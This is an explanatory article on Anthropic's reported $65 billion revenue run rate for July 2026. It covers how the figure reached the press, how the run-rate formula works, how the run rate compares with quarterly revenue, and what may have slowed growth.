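# Anthropic's $65 billion revenue run rate of July 2026

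## What was reported in August 2026, and what Anthropic sells

In August 2026, several news organizations reported that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, had reached a revenue run rate of more than $65 billion by the end of July. A run rate is recent sales scaled up to a full year, so it measures the current pace of sales rather than the money earned over a year. According to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), the run rate was $47 billion in May and about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic was still a private company when the reports appeared, and it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026.

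### How the figure became public

Unnamed people gave the press the $65 billion figure, which Anthropic had shared with its investors. Bloomberg published it first, on Monday 17 August. Outlook Business, an Indian magazine that summarized Bloomberg's story, said the figure was part of a regular update to investors and that the run rate had grown more than sevenfold since the end of 2025. Reuters followed the same day, citing one person "familiar with the matter", who also mentioned ongoing financial updates. CNBC also reported the figure that Monday. Benzinga's *Anthropic Hits $65 Billion Annualized Revenue Run Rate* (2026) relays CNBC's account that Anthropic had shared it with investors over the weekend.

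Three newsrooms reported the number, but they seem to have been reporting the same communication from Anthropic to its investors. Their agreement is good evidence that Anthropic gave investors the $65 billion figure, but weaker evidence of how much Anthropic was actually selling, because the figure in every report originally came from the company.

Two days earlier, Bloomberg had published a firmer figure, for a quarter that had already ended. *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) drew on documents that Anthropic was showing to prospective investors and that the reporters had seen. The documents showed preliminary revenue of more than $11.5 billion for April to June, compared with $4.73 billion in the first quarter and $787 million in the second quarter of 2025. The reporters warned that the figures could change, and a representative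 of Anthropic declined to comment. Reuters had reported on Friday 14 August that Anthropic was projecting revenue of roughly $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. Readers thus got a forecast, a quarterly result and an annualized pace within four days, and could easily confuse them.

Some of the press reported the run rate as revenue. *Anthropic's annual revenue run rate reportedly hits $65 billion* (Edwards, 2026), a Fortune newsletter of 18 August, put the item under the heading "Anthropic books $65 billion in revenues". *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) later reported from the company's filing that Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, far less than the heading claimed.

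Anthropic did not publicly confirm the July figure at the time. *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says*, an article on the technology site The Next Web, said that the company had not published the figure. It advised readers to treat the number as "directional rather than definitive", since numbers that a company shares with investors shortly before a share sale are part of a pitch. The May figure of $47 billion was better sourced, because Anthropic (2026) had announced it in a statement of 28 May about a new round of funding.

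The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) gave a reason to believe Anthropic's spring run rates, which some people had dismissed because they came from the company itself. Anthropic had included them in its funding announcements, and lying to investors who had just invested $65 billion would be securities fraud. The true numbers would also come out once Anthropic filed for a public listing. Most of this argument also applies to the July figure, because Anthropic gave that to investors too. But Anthropic had not stated the July figure publicly, so in August outsiders knew it only at second hand and had no company statement to hold Anthropic to.

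Anthropic's later filings allow a partial check of the August reports. The reported second-quarter revenue was almost exactly right. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) puts it at $11.555 billion, based on the second amendment to the company's share-offering document. Bloomberg had reported in early June that Anthropic expected $10.9 billion, so the leaked expectation was a little low. The run rate can be checked only loosely, because the later figures are not for July. The amendment gives about $81 billion for 31 October, and Ehsan calculates about $71 billion for 30 September. The $65 billion reported for July fits well enough between $47 billion in May and $71 billion in September, so the August reports were probably accurate about it.

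### The company and its products

Anthropic was founded in 2021 and is based in San Francisco. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of its seven co-founders, are its chief executive and president. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the business affects and against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit.

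Anthropic's product is Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that take in and produce text, including working computer code. The first Claude model came out in March 2023. InterCapital, an investment firm, describes three tiers: Opus is for complex reasoning and long tasks, Sonnet handles most everyday use, and Haiku is the fast, cheap model for work such as sorting customer-support requests. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was also selling Fable, a model priced above Opus.

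Customers buy access to these models, which run in data centers, rather than copies of them. One way to get access is through Anthropic's own apps: the Claude assistant, the programming tool Claude Code, and Cowork, a tool for office work. Another is the application programming interface, or API, which lets a customer's software send text to Claude and receive the answer without anyone typing into a chat window. A business can use the API to build Claude into its own product. Vercel, a company whose tools help developers make websites, uses Claude internally and offers it to the developers on its platform.

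Finally, Anthropic sells Claude through the big cloud platforms, which rent out computing power and software to other businesses. A company that already buys its computing from Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure can get Claude there too. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, also sell Anthropic the computing power Claude runs on and own large stakes in Anthropic.

### How customers pay

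Anthropic measures the use of its models in tokens, small units of text, and sets its API prices per million tokens. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, gave the prices in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an interview from before the share offering. Claude Opus 5 then cost $5 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $25 per million output tokens (the text the model writes). Fable 5 cost twice as much for both. Rolfes also put the price of a word written by Opus 5 at about 0.0033 cents, which implies roughly four tokens for every three words.

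Suppose a customer sends Opus 5 a report of 30,000 words and asks for a summary of 750. The report is about 40,000 input tokens, which cost 20 cents, and the summary is about 1,000 output tokens, which cost 2.5 cents. Rolfes calculates that a run rate of $65 billion corresponds to about $5.4 billion a month. Anthropic would have to sell 24 billion such summaries a month to bring in that much.

Requests for summaries alone do not produce such volumes. Rolfes names Claude Code as the biggest driver of growth and points to customers who deploy more and more agents, which are models that carry out a job in many steps with little supervision. Agents use more tokens per task, which raises the customer's bill.

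Fees of this sort are consumption revenue, which rises and falls with how much a customer uses the models. Subscription revenue comes from fixed periodic fees for access to Claude. Both sides can easily predict subscription fees, but consumption is harder to predict. Willison relays an extreme case from Axios, in which an AI consultant said a client had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to set usage limits on its employees' Claude licenses. The story is anonymous and second-hand, so it may well be exaggerated. But as Willison noted, multiplying that one month by twelve would add $6 billion to an annualized run rate, and a customer who has just received such a bill is unlikely to spend that much again.

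Rolfes called Anthropic's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Customers who build their work around Claude will probably keep paying, but many have not promised to. Rolfes also expects pricing to change, with subscriptions disappearing and customers eventually paying for each completed task instead of the tokens it used.

### What the money has to cover

Anthropic uses computing power both to train models and to run them for customers. Training means running vast amounts of data through a model on specialized chips and adjusting it until it performs well. This happens before the model brings in any revenue, and it costs the same whether the model attracts a thousand customers or a million. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, costs more as use grows, because each request occupies chips and uses electricity for as long as the answer takes.

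The second kind of cost sets the business apart from ordinary software, where serving one more user costs the seller almost nothing. Anthropic's list prices therefore give little idea of what it earns on a sale. Rolfes said in the interview that the $5 and the $25 are what customers pay, and that outsiders did not know what it cost Anthropic to provide the service.

Training is why AI companies need so much money in advance. For example, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported later in August that Anthropic could pay SpaceX tens of billions of dollars for computing power within three years, under just one of its agreements with data center owners.

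Reported revenue is what a company earned from customers in a past period under US accounting rules (GAAP). Operating profit is what remains after subtracting the costs of running the business. Net profit or loss also includes everything else, such as interest, taxes and changes in the value of financial contracts. Many companies also publish adjusted operating income, which they define themselves and which leaves out items such as pay in shares.

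These measures gave very different results for Anthropic. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.3 billion and adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion, yet under GAAP it lost about $80 billion, as Tully reported. Most of that loss did not involve paying anyone. Anthropic had raised money with convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. When a company's value rises sharply, so does the value of notes that convert into its stock, and the accounting rules treat the increase as a loss. The documents that Bloomberg saw in August mentioned only that adjusted operating income for the second quarter was positive. That was true, but adjusted operating income was also the most flattering of the profit measures.

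### A private company on its way to the stock market

The August reports came while Anthropic was preparing for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the general public, after which anyone can trade them on a stock exchange. Before an IPO, a company can raise money only through private deals with investors. Fiegerman (2026) explained in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion* that a listing gives a company access to the widest possible range of investors and makes it easier for early backers and employees to turn their stakes into cash.

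On 28 May, Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion from private investors in its Series H round, led by the investment firms Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital. This sum, which investors paid for shares, matches the July run rate, an annualized pace of sales to customers, only by coincidence. It included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised, $5 billion of it from Amazon. The memory chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also took part.

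The May round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, including the new money. The valuation had been $380 billion in February and $183 billion in December 2025, the latter according to Fortune (2026). The round made Anthropic the most valuable AI startup in the world, ahead of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, according to Quartz (2026). The valuation was about 20 times that month's run rate, which makes sense only if sales keep growing fast, so a new run rate in August was news.

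On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a draft S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. An S-1 is the registration document that a company must file before it sells shares to the public, and it includes the company's accounts, a description of its business and the risks it faces. Anthropic had not yet set the number of shares or their price, and said the filing gave it "the option to go public" once the SEC had finished its review.

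The submission was confidential, so the SEC's staff could read the draft, which detailed Anthropic's finances, but the public could not. Throughout the summer, the company met investors and showed them figures, while everyone else depended on what those investors and other insiders told reporters. Anthropic filed the S-1 publicly on 26 October, ten weeks after the Bloomberg story.

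## How the run rate is calculated and how it differs from revenue

Anthropic calculates its run rate in two parts, one for each way its customers pay. It multiplies the consumption revenue of the last 28 days by 13, multiplies one month's subscription revenue by 12, and adds the results:

> Run rate = 13 × consumption revenue of the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription revenue

Outsiders learned Anthropic's method gradually. Around March 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI multiplied its total revenue for a recent four-week period by 13, and that Anthropic took a similar approach. On 27 May, Karen Kwok still warned in *Anthropic’s turbo-growth is only half the AI story*, a column for the commentary service Reuters Breakingviews, that definitions of run-rate revenue "can be slippery". Within days, "a person familiar with the matter" had given her Anthropic's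 definition, which Willison quoted on his blog on 31 May.

Anthropic confirmed the definition in its S-1 of 26 October, which contained the same formula but left the figure for an amendment (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). The first amendment still didn't include the figure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic added it on 10 November, reporting $81 billion for the end of October. Since the definition leaked in May matches the one filed in October, Anthropic almost certainly used it for the July figure as well.

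Many people use a simpler rule and multiply the last month's revenue by twelve. Peers described annualized revenue that way, "loosely speaking", in *Anthropic’s Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued* in the spring. Rolfes used the same rule to calculate his figure of $5.4 billion a month.

Multiplying a calendar month's revenue by twelve comes close, but the length of the month distorts the result. January times twelve represents 372 days and February only 336, so a company with steady daily usage would seem to shrink by almost 10% between the two. Thirteen 28-day periods always make 364 days. Each period also contains exactly four of each day of the week, while July 2026 had 23 weekdays and August only 21, a difference that matters to a company that sells mainly to businesses. Subscriptions don't have this problem, because a $20 monthly plan brings in $20 however long the month is.

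### A worked example for $65 billion

Anthropic did not publish the two parts of the July figure, but its later accounts allow an estimate. Consumption made up 79% of revenue from January to September 2026 and subscriptions 21%, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile by an investment research firm that drew on the filing. If the July run rate had the same mix, the sum looks like this:

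| | Share of $65 billion | Divided by | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | $51.35 billion | 13 | $3.95 billion in 28 days |
| Subscriptions | $13.65 billion | 12 | $1.14 billion in a month |

Anthropic's actual sales in the window were thus less than 8% of the $65 billion run rate, and the rest comes from multiplying those sales to get an annual figure.

If customers had used Claude 10% more during those 28 days, Anthropic would have earned an extra $395 million. The run rate would have risen by thirteen times that, or about $5.1 billion, to just over $70 billion. If usage then returned to its previous level, Anthropic would keep the $395 million but would not earn the other $4.7 billion. A 10% rise in subscriptions would add only about $1.4 billion to the run rate.

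The 79/21 split is a nine-month average, and July's split may have been different, but that would hardly change the result. If consumption were 70% of the total, the same 10% would add $4.6 billion, and at 85% it would add $5.5 billion.

### Why the run rate is higher than reported revenue

Reported revenue was $11.555 billion in the second quarter and $16.956 billion in the third. Multiplied by four, those figures give annual rates of $46.2 billion and $67.8 billion. In the year to the end of June, Anthropic's revenue was about $19.7 billion, less than a third of the run rate that investors heard about in August.

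| Measure | Period behind it | Yearly figure |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over twelve months | July 2025 to June 2026 | $19.7 billion |
| Second-quarter revenue × 4 | April to June 2026 | $46.2 billion |
| Run rate, end of July | July 2026 | more than $65 billion |
| Third-quarter revenue × 4 | July to September 2026 | $67.8 billion |
| Run rate, end of September | September 2026 | about $71 billion |
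| Run rate, end of October | October 2026 | about $81 billion |

All of these figures are gross, meaning they include the share of sales that resellers keep, so they differ mainly in the period they cover.

When sales grow steadily, the average over any period is roughly the pace at its midpoint. The midpoint of a quarter is about 45 days before its end, while the midpoint of a 28-day window is only 14 days before its end. A run rate based on the last 28 days of a quarter therefore reflects the pace of sales about a month later than the quarter's revenue does, and it should exceed that revenue, annualized, by about one month's growth. If sales are flat, the two figures are the same, and if sales are shrinking, the run rate is lower.

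The run rate of about $71 billion at the end of September was 5% above the annualized third quarter, which fits its growth of about 4.5% a month between July and September. The July run rate was much further above the annualized second quarter because more time separates the two. The middle of the second quarter was 16 May, about nine weeks before the middle of the July window, and Anthropic was growing very fast in those weeks.

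When revenue is growing this fast, the choice of period can greatly change the run rate. On 27 May, to be conservative, Kwok annualized Anthropic's expected revenue for the first half of 2026 and got about $31 billion. The next day Anthropic announced a run rate of $47 billion. Both numbers were reasonable, but Kwok's included January, when the company was far smaller.

### Whether third-quarter revenue bears out the July figure

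In August The Next Web compared the $65 billion with annualized second-quarter revenue and concluded that July must have been "running far hotter" than the months before it. The site said this might well be true but cautioned that the figure rested on the steepest and most recent part of the revenue curve. At the time, there was a real possibility that July was a single exceptional month. Anthropic published its third-quarter revenue on 2 November, so readers can now check whether it was.

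At a run rate of $65 billion and with the split assumed above, customers were using about $141 million worth of Claude a day. Thirty-one days of that, plus a month of subscriptions, gives revenue of about $5.5 billion for July. Subtracting that from the quarter's $16.956 billion leaves about $11.4 billion for August and September, a yearly pace of roughly $68.5 billion. That falls between July's $65 billion and the $71 billion that Ehsan calculated for the end of September, as it should if the July figure was right.

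A badly wrong July figure would not fit the quarter's revenue. If the true pace had been $50 billion, Anthropic would have needed to average an annualized $76 billion in August and September, more than its run rate at the end of September. If it had been $75 billion, sales would have had to fall to a pace of about $63 billion and then recover. If sales rose through the quarter and averaged a pace of no more than $71 billion in August and September, the July pace must have been between about $60 billion and $67 billion.

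The lower end of that range depends on Ehsan's estimate for September, and the third-quarter accounts are unaudited. Still, the revenue supports the July figure. Anthropic earned slightly more per day in August and September than in July, so July was not an unusually high month.

### Anthropic's own cautions

Anthropic's amendment of 10 November included warnings about the October run rate that apply equally to July's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that the October figure relied on internal data that no outside party had verified, and that actual revenue "may differ materially". Ehsan lists further warnings: the measure does not replace GAAP revenue, it is not a forecast, holidays can affect it, and it can include money from customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its usage policies.

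The run rate formula uses only past sales, although Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) described a run rate as "an estimate of future annual revenue", and Rolfes called the July figure a "forward-looking projection" in the Morningstar interview. Because the formula leaves out growth, the July figure was too low as a guide to the following months. It is also not a forecast of Anthropic's 2026 revenue. Revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion, so reaching $65 billion for the calendar year would take almost $32 billion in the fourth quarter, and even October's annual pace of $81 billion yields only about $20 billion a quarter.

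The formula also assumes that prices stay the same. At Sacra's prices, Opus 5.5 costs a fifth less per token than Opus 5 did in the summer, so a customer who switched and sent the same amount of text would pay a fifth less than the July figure implied. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported from the first amendment that contractual discounts and the price cuts that came with new models lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Higher usage more than made up for this, but a formula based on the last 28 days could not have guaranteed that it would.

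Anthropic said in its S-1 that it did not expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates and warned that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all", according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Most share-offering documents include such warnings, partly to protect companies from lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence that Anthropic expected trouble.

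The revenue that followed agrees with the run rate figure, so the lack of verification matters less, at least for July. The two measures still differ because US accounting rules determine what a company may count as revenue and when, while Anthropic defined its run rate itself and could change the definition.

Holidays can lower the run rate because people use Claude for work. Each 28-day window has 20 weekdays, so if every customer took the same weekday off, consumption would drop by up to 5%. At July's level, that would reduce the run rate by about $2.6 billion. A real holiday has a smaller effect because customers are in different countries and some of their software runs unattended.

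The dates happened to favor the July figure slightly. If the window ended on 31 July, it began on 4 July and just missed Friday 3 July, when many Americans had the day off for Independence Day. The window for the end of September included Labor Day, which may explain a small part of the jump to $81 billion in October. The run rate of about $9 billion for the end of 2025 presumably came from a window that included Christmas, which would make the sevenfold growth since then look somewhat larger than it was. On the other hand, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions claims that usage is generally lower in the third quarter. If those claims are right, July was a weak month to extrapolate from, and the $65 billion figure was too low.

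Customers who broke Anthropic's rules accounted for an estimated 5% to 7% of revenue from January to September, according to Sacra. The same share of the July run rate would be $3.3 billion to $4.6 billion. Reported revenue also includes payments from these customers, but Anthropic has already earned that money. Annualizing the revenue projects their payments over a full year, even though Anthropic may close their accounts as soon as it identifies them.

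### Why "annual recurring revenue" is a poor name for it

Analysts often call the run rate ARR, which usually stands for annual recurring revenue, a term from subscription software. PitchBook (2026) credited Anthropic with "$47 billion ARR" after the May announcement, and PitchBook's Rolfes also used ARR for the $65 billion figure. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, uses ARR to mean "annualized run-rate revenue". That is accurate, but readers may still take the abbreviation to mean recurring revenue.

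In subscription software, ARR is the yearly value of the subscriptions in force. A firm with 1,000 customers who each pay $1,200 a year has ARR of $1.2 million. ARR changes when a customer joins, leaves or switches plans, but not with how much customers use the product. Investors like it because most customers renew, so this year's ARR is a good first guess at next year's revenue.

Anthropic's subscriptions fit this description fairly well, although customers on monthly plans can leave at the end of any month. Its usage fees, about four fifths of the total, do not fit it. For example, Anthropic's self-service business plan starts at $20 per person per month with annual billing, according to Sacra, and usage is charged separately. A company that buys the plan for 100 employees pays a fixed $2,000 a month, or $24,000 a year, which is recurring revenue in the ordinary sense. If the employees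 also use $30,000 worth of tokens in four weeks, Anthropic's formula adds $390,000 to the run rate, even though the company has not agreed to buy any more tokens.

Sacra reports that at the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet recognized. That is less than a fifth of the run rate on the same date, or about ten weeks of sales at that pace. Most of the run rate therefore depends on customers choosing to keep using Claude.

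So far customers have chosen to use more of Claude, and a company that has built it into its own product can't easily stop. But budgets can limit usage. Kwok gives the example of Uber, whose chief technology officer said the company had used up its AI budget for the whole year by April. Projecting Uber's spending in those months over a full year would have given a figure well above its budget. Uber could raise its budget or cut its usage, and the run rate would have been the same in either case until it decided.

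## How revenue grew from 2025 to late 2026

Anthropic's run rate rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to about $81 billion at the end of October 2026. Anthropic itself announced many of the figures in between, usually together with a funding round or a large partnership. Its September 2025 announcement of a funding round gives the figures for the start of that year and for August. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gives one for July 2025. For 2026, the investor newsletter Augment Pulse relayed Anthropic's February statement, Axios' April column *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* gives a figure for early March, and Willison collected the company's statements from April and May.

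| Date | Run rate | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about $1 billion | Anthropic, September 2025 |
| July 2025 | $4 billion | The Next Web |
| August 2025 | more than $5 billion | Anthropic, September 2025 |
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | Anthropic, in Willison |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | Anthropic, in Augment Pulse |
| Early March 2026 | $19 billion | Axios |
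| 6 April 2026 | more than $30 billion | Anthropic, in Willison |
| May 2026 | more than $47 billion | Anthropic, in Willison |
| End of July 2026 | more than $65 billion | Unnamed person, in Reuters |
| 30 September 2026 | about $71 billion | Calculation by Ehsan |
| 31 October 2026 | about $81 billion | Second amendment to the S-1, in Ehsan |

Anthropic usually said only that its run rate had passed a round number, so the exact dates are uncertain and the growth rates are approximate. From the end of December to 6 April, the run rate grew by about 46% a month. Between May and the end of July, it grew by 11% to 17% a month, depending on when in May it passed $47 billion. It grew by about 4.5% a month in August and September, and by 14% in October.

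Growth had already fallen by more than half when investors received the July figure. Few readers would have guessed this from Benzinga's August headline about "explosive growth."

### Sevenfold since December, about fourteenfold in a year

Several reports in August said that the run rate had grown sevenfold, which is correct for the seven months from the end of 2025 to July 2026. The increase since the summer of 2025 is about twice as large.

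| Starting point | Run rate then | $65 billion divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 7.2 |
| August 2025 | $5 billion | 13 |
| July 2025 | $4 billion | 16 |

Axios, following Bloomberg, described a sevenfold increase in the seven months since the end of 2025. Benzinga, relaying CNBC's story, instead wrote of a sevenfold increase "from a year earlier", under the heading "Anthropic Revenue Soars Seven Times in a Year". Somebody at Benzinga or CNBC probably shortened "since the end of last year" to "since last year". The mistake was easy to make because the same reports also included a year-over-year figure, a more than 14-fold increase in second-quarter revenue.

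Edwards had the right starting date but again mistook the run rate, which was then $9 billion, for revenue. Revenue for all of 2025 was $4.585 billion, about half that.

The one-year version must be wrong, because a run rate of $9 billion in July 2025 would have meant revenue of at least $2.3 billion in the third quarter, and Anthropic reported $1.382 billion. The quarterly figures also help to choose between growth multiples of 13 and 16. Revenue in the second and third quarters of 2025 corresponds to a yearly pace of $3.1 billion in mid-May and $5.5 billion in mid-August. Steady growth between those dates gives about $4.6 billion for mid-July, and $65 billion is 14 times that.

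For comparison, Axios noted that Google's revenue grew from about $400 million in 2002 to $6 billion in 2005, a fifteenfold increase and the fastest of its kind until then.

### Revenue by quarter

Two of the quarterly figures in the table of reported revenue below were calculated by subtraction. Sacra gives revenue of $2.545 billion for the first nine months of 2025 and $4.585 billion for the year, which leaves $2.040 billion for the fourth quarter. Subtracting the second and third quarters from the nine-month total leaves $376 million for the first quarter. This is consistent with the $1.16 billion for the first half of 2025 that Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, took from the S-1.

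| Quarter | Revenue | Growth over previous quarter | Multiple of the same quarter a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.376 billion | | |
| Q2 2025 | $0.787 billion | 109% | |
| Q3 2025 | $1.382 billion | 76% | |
| Q4 2025 | $2.040 billion | 48% | |
| Q1 2026 | $4.731 billion | 132% | 12.6 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.555 billion | 144% | 14.7 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.956 billion | 47% | 12.3 |

Anthropic earned more revenue in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025. Quarterly growth then peaked at 144% in the second quarter and fell to 47% in the third. The year-on-year column hardly shows this drop because it still includes the growth from the second quarter.

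Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and by $5.4 billion in the third. Because the increase shrank in dollars as well as in percentage terms, the company's larger size does not fully explain the slowdown.

However, growth had also slowed through 2025, to 48% in the fourth quarter, and anyone extrapolating from that would have badly underestimated revenue in 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, growth returned to its late-2025 rate, with quarterly revenue about eight times as large.

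The Financial Times first reported the slowdown on 14 October, in an article about a private meeting between Anthropic's executives and investors. Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, noted that the newspaper's anonymous source had not said whether the $16.8 billion included the share that resellers keep. The figure in the filing includes that share and was slightly higher.

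### What drove the rise

Most of the increase came from customers who were already paying Anthropic a year earlier. Rijo reports from the filing that net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, meaning that the same group of customers was paying about nine times as much as a year before. Total revenue grew roughly twelvefold over the year. If the retention figure covers all customers, those who joined before the autumn of 2025 account for about three quarters of revenue.

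Anthropic's customers can increase their spending ninefold without hiring anyone, because they pay for the work that the models do. Ordinary software companies can't grow like this, because a customer with 100 employees has no use for 900 licenses. Sacra explains that an agent may call the model many times while it reads a company's code, edits files and runs tests. Spending depends much more on the number and length of tasks than on the number of users.

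Such a job uses many tokens because the model generally has to receive the earlier material again at every step. Suppose an agent needs 40 steps to fix a fault in a program and sends the model 50,000 tokens of code at each step. The input comes to two million tokens, and the model might return 20,000. At the summer price of Opus 5, the input costs $10 and the output 50 cents. The total of $10.50 is more than 45 times the 22.5 cents that a summary of a 30,000-word report costs at the same prices. Discounts for repeated input would reduce the bill considerably, but the repair would still cost far more than the summary.

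Programmers were the first to hand over this kind of work in large amounts. In *不到一年增长超七倍，Anthropic年化收入突破650亿美元*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) agrees with PitchBook's Rolfes that Claude Code was the main driver of growth. Wheatley also credits the many new models Anthropic released during the year.

The new models probably increased revenue because they made longer tasks practical. An agent that makes a serious mistake every few steps can't finish a 40-step repair, however cheap its tokens are. Customers therefore have reason to buy more tokens when a model becomes more reliable, even if the price stays the same.

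It is harder to say which models brought in the money. The Next Web named Mythos, a cybersecurity model, as a recent source of growth and reported that it had found more than 10,000 previously unknown software flaws. But Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, so its direct sales may be small. Billing data from Ramp, a company that provides credit cards to businesses, suggest that Fable, the most capable model on general sale, wasn't the main earner either. Willison notes that Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of what Ramp's customers spent on Anthropic's models in July. Fable came third, behind Sonnet 4.6 with 8.3%.

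### Price cuts

Anthropic estimates in its filing that price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by roughly $600 million, Nolan reported. No other figure in the filing bears directly on the slowdown. Without the cuts and discounts, revenue would have been about $17.6 billion and growth 52% instead of 47%. They therefore explain about 5 of the 97 percentage points by which growth fell.

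Even that estimate may be too high, because some customers presumably used Claude more when it became cheaper. But it may also leave out customers who moved from an expensive model to a cheaper one whose price had not changed. Fortune (2026) reported in August that companies were settling for models that were good enough. Anthropic itself said that Opus 5 came close to Fable 5 at half the price. A customer who switched from Fable 5 to Opus 5 would have to double its usage for Anthropic to earn the same.

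According to *Growing price pressure in the AI market*, the average price customers paid for Anthropic's models had reportedly fallen by nearly 25% since mid-July. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's estimate that it lost $600 million in revenue. Consumption revenue in August and September was about $9 billion. The same usage at prices a third higher would have brought in $12 billion, so the loss would be $3 billion, five times the estimate. Switching away from Fable could not explain the difference if Fable's share of spending was as small as in Ramp's data. The 25% figure may come from unusually price-sensitive customers, and Anthropic's estimate is the better guide to the company as a whole.

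Even a $3 billion loss would not account for most of the slowdown. Adding it back gives third-quarter growth of about 73%, half the second-quarter rate.

### The June suspension

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, under export-control rules, to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (gonioai.pages.dev, *US government orders Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access*, 2026). *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, published in August, reported that revenue growth suffered in June, largely because the government had limited the release of Fable, and then recovered.

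It is unclear from the reported figures whether June was weak. If Anthropic's run rate passed $47 billion in the first week of May, a smooth climb to July's $65 billion would have produced about $12.5 billion of revenue in the second quarter. Actual revenue was almost $1 billion lower, which would mean that June was weak. If the run rate passed $47 billion in the last week of May, a smooth climb would have produced about $11.5 billion, almost exactly what Anthropic reported, and there would be no shortfall to attribute to the suspension.

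June also falls in the second quarter, which had 144% growth. Sales lost only in June would have lowered growth in the second quarter and raised it in the third. The suspension could have reduced third-quarter growth only if its effects lasted, for example if customers had moved to a competitor and stayed there. Companies were paying for Fable again in July, and growth was slowest in August and September, so the suspension itself is a poor explanation for the slowdown.

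Its aftermath is a better candidate. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* mentions data retention rules that the Trump administration imposed, and Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic discusses Fable's data retention issues in the S-1. A law firm or bank may refuse to send data to a model if the provider has to keep a copy. But customers who avoided Fable for this reason could use Opus instead, so Anthropic would have lost only part of their spending.

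### Rival models and the summer season

The other explanations come from commentators, not the filing. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models compared poorly with its competitors' in practical quality for a time. He writes that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. OpenAI had also released GPT 5.6 in July at a much lower price than Fable 5, and its sales picked up afterwards. Fortune adds that OpenAI cut the developer price of one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 20%.

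Anthropic's growth was lowest in the two months after GPT 5.6 came out, which fits this explanation better than it fits the suspension. Companies that buy through an API can also switch suppliers fairly easily. But nobody has published figures on how much business moved from Anthropic to OpenAI in those months. Both companies were growing, so OpenAI's gains may have come largely from new spending. Mowshowitz's remarks about the Opus models are one commentator's impression, and Opus 4.8 was the best-selling model in Ramp's July data.

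The supposed summer lull could also have played a part, since many office workers take time off in August and give agents fewer tasks. But growth in 2025 offers little support for a large seasonal effect. It was 76% in the third quarter and fell to 48% in the fourth, when it should have recovered from a summer lull. One year is not much evidence, though, and Christmas also lowers fourth-quarter growth.

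October 2026 fits the seasonal explanation better. The run rate rose by $10 billion that month, after rising by only about $6 billion over the previous two months. Returning office workers could have caused some of the increase, but so could better models or a few large customers. Mowshowitz wrote on 28 October that growth was probably picking up again, and Anthropic published a figure supporting this two weeks later.

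Competition from cheaper and better models seems the most important of these explanations. Price cuts seem to be a smaller part of the same pressure, though they are better documented. Much of the fall may need no special cause. Revenue had more than doubled in each of the previous two quarters as companies adopted agents for the first time, which each customer can do only once.

### Earlier guidance and the warning in the filing

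Despite the slowdown, Anthropic did better than it had told investors to expect. The Next Web reported on 1 June that the company expected its run rate to exceed $50 billion by the end of July. The actual figure, $65 billion, was 30% higher. The article's subheading wrongly presents $50 billion as a level Anthropic had already passed.

The forecast was modest. Anthropic had announced a run rate of more than $47 billion four days before The Next Web's article appeared, so it needed to grow only about 6% in two months. Companies that are about to sell shares have good reason to set targets they can beat. But the article appeared eleven days before the government's order, so Anthropic beat the target despite a setback that it had probably not factored in.

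Anthropic warned in the filing that its run rate growth will slow, possibly sharply, Ehsan reports. It also wrote that stricter action against customers who break its rules could reduce revenue and growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026).

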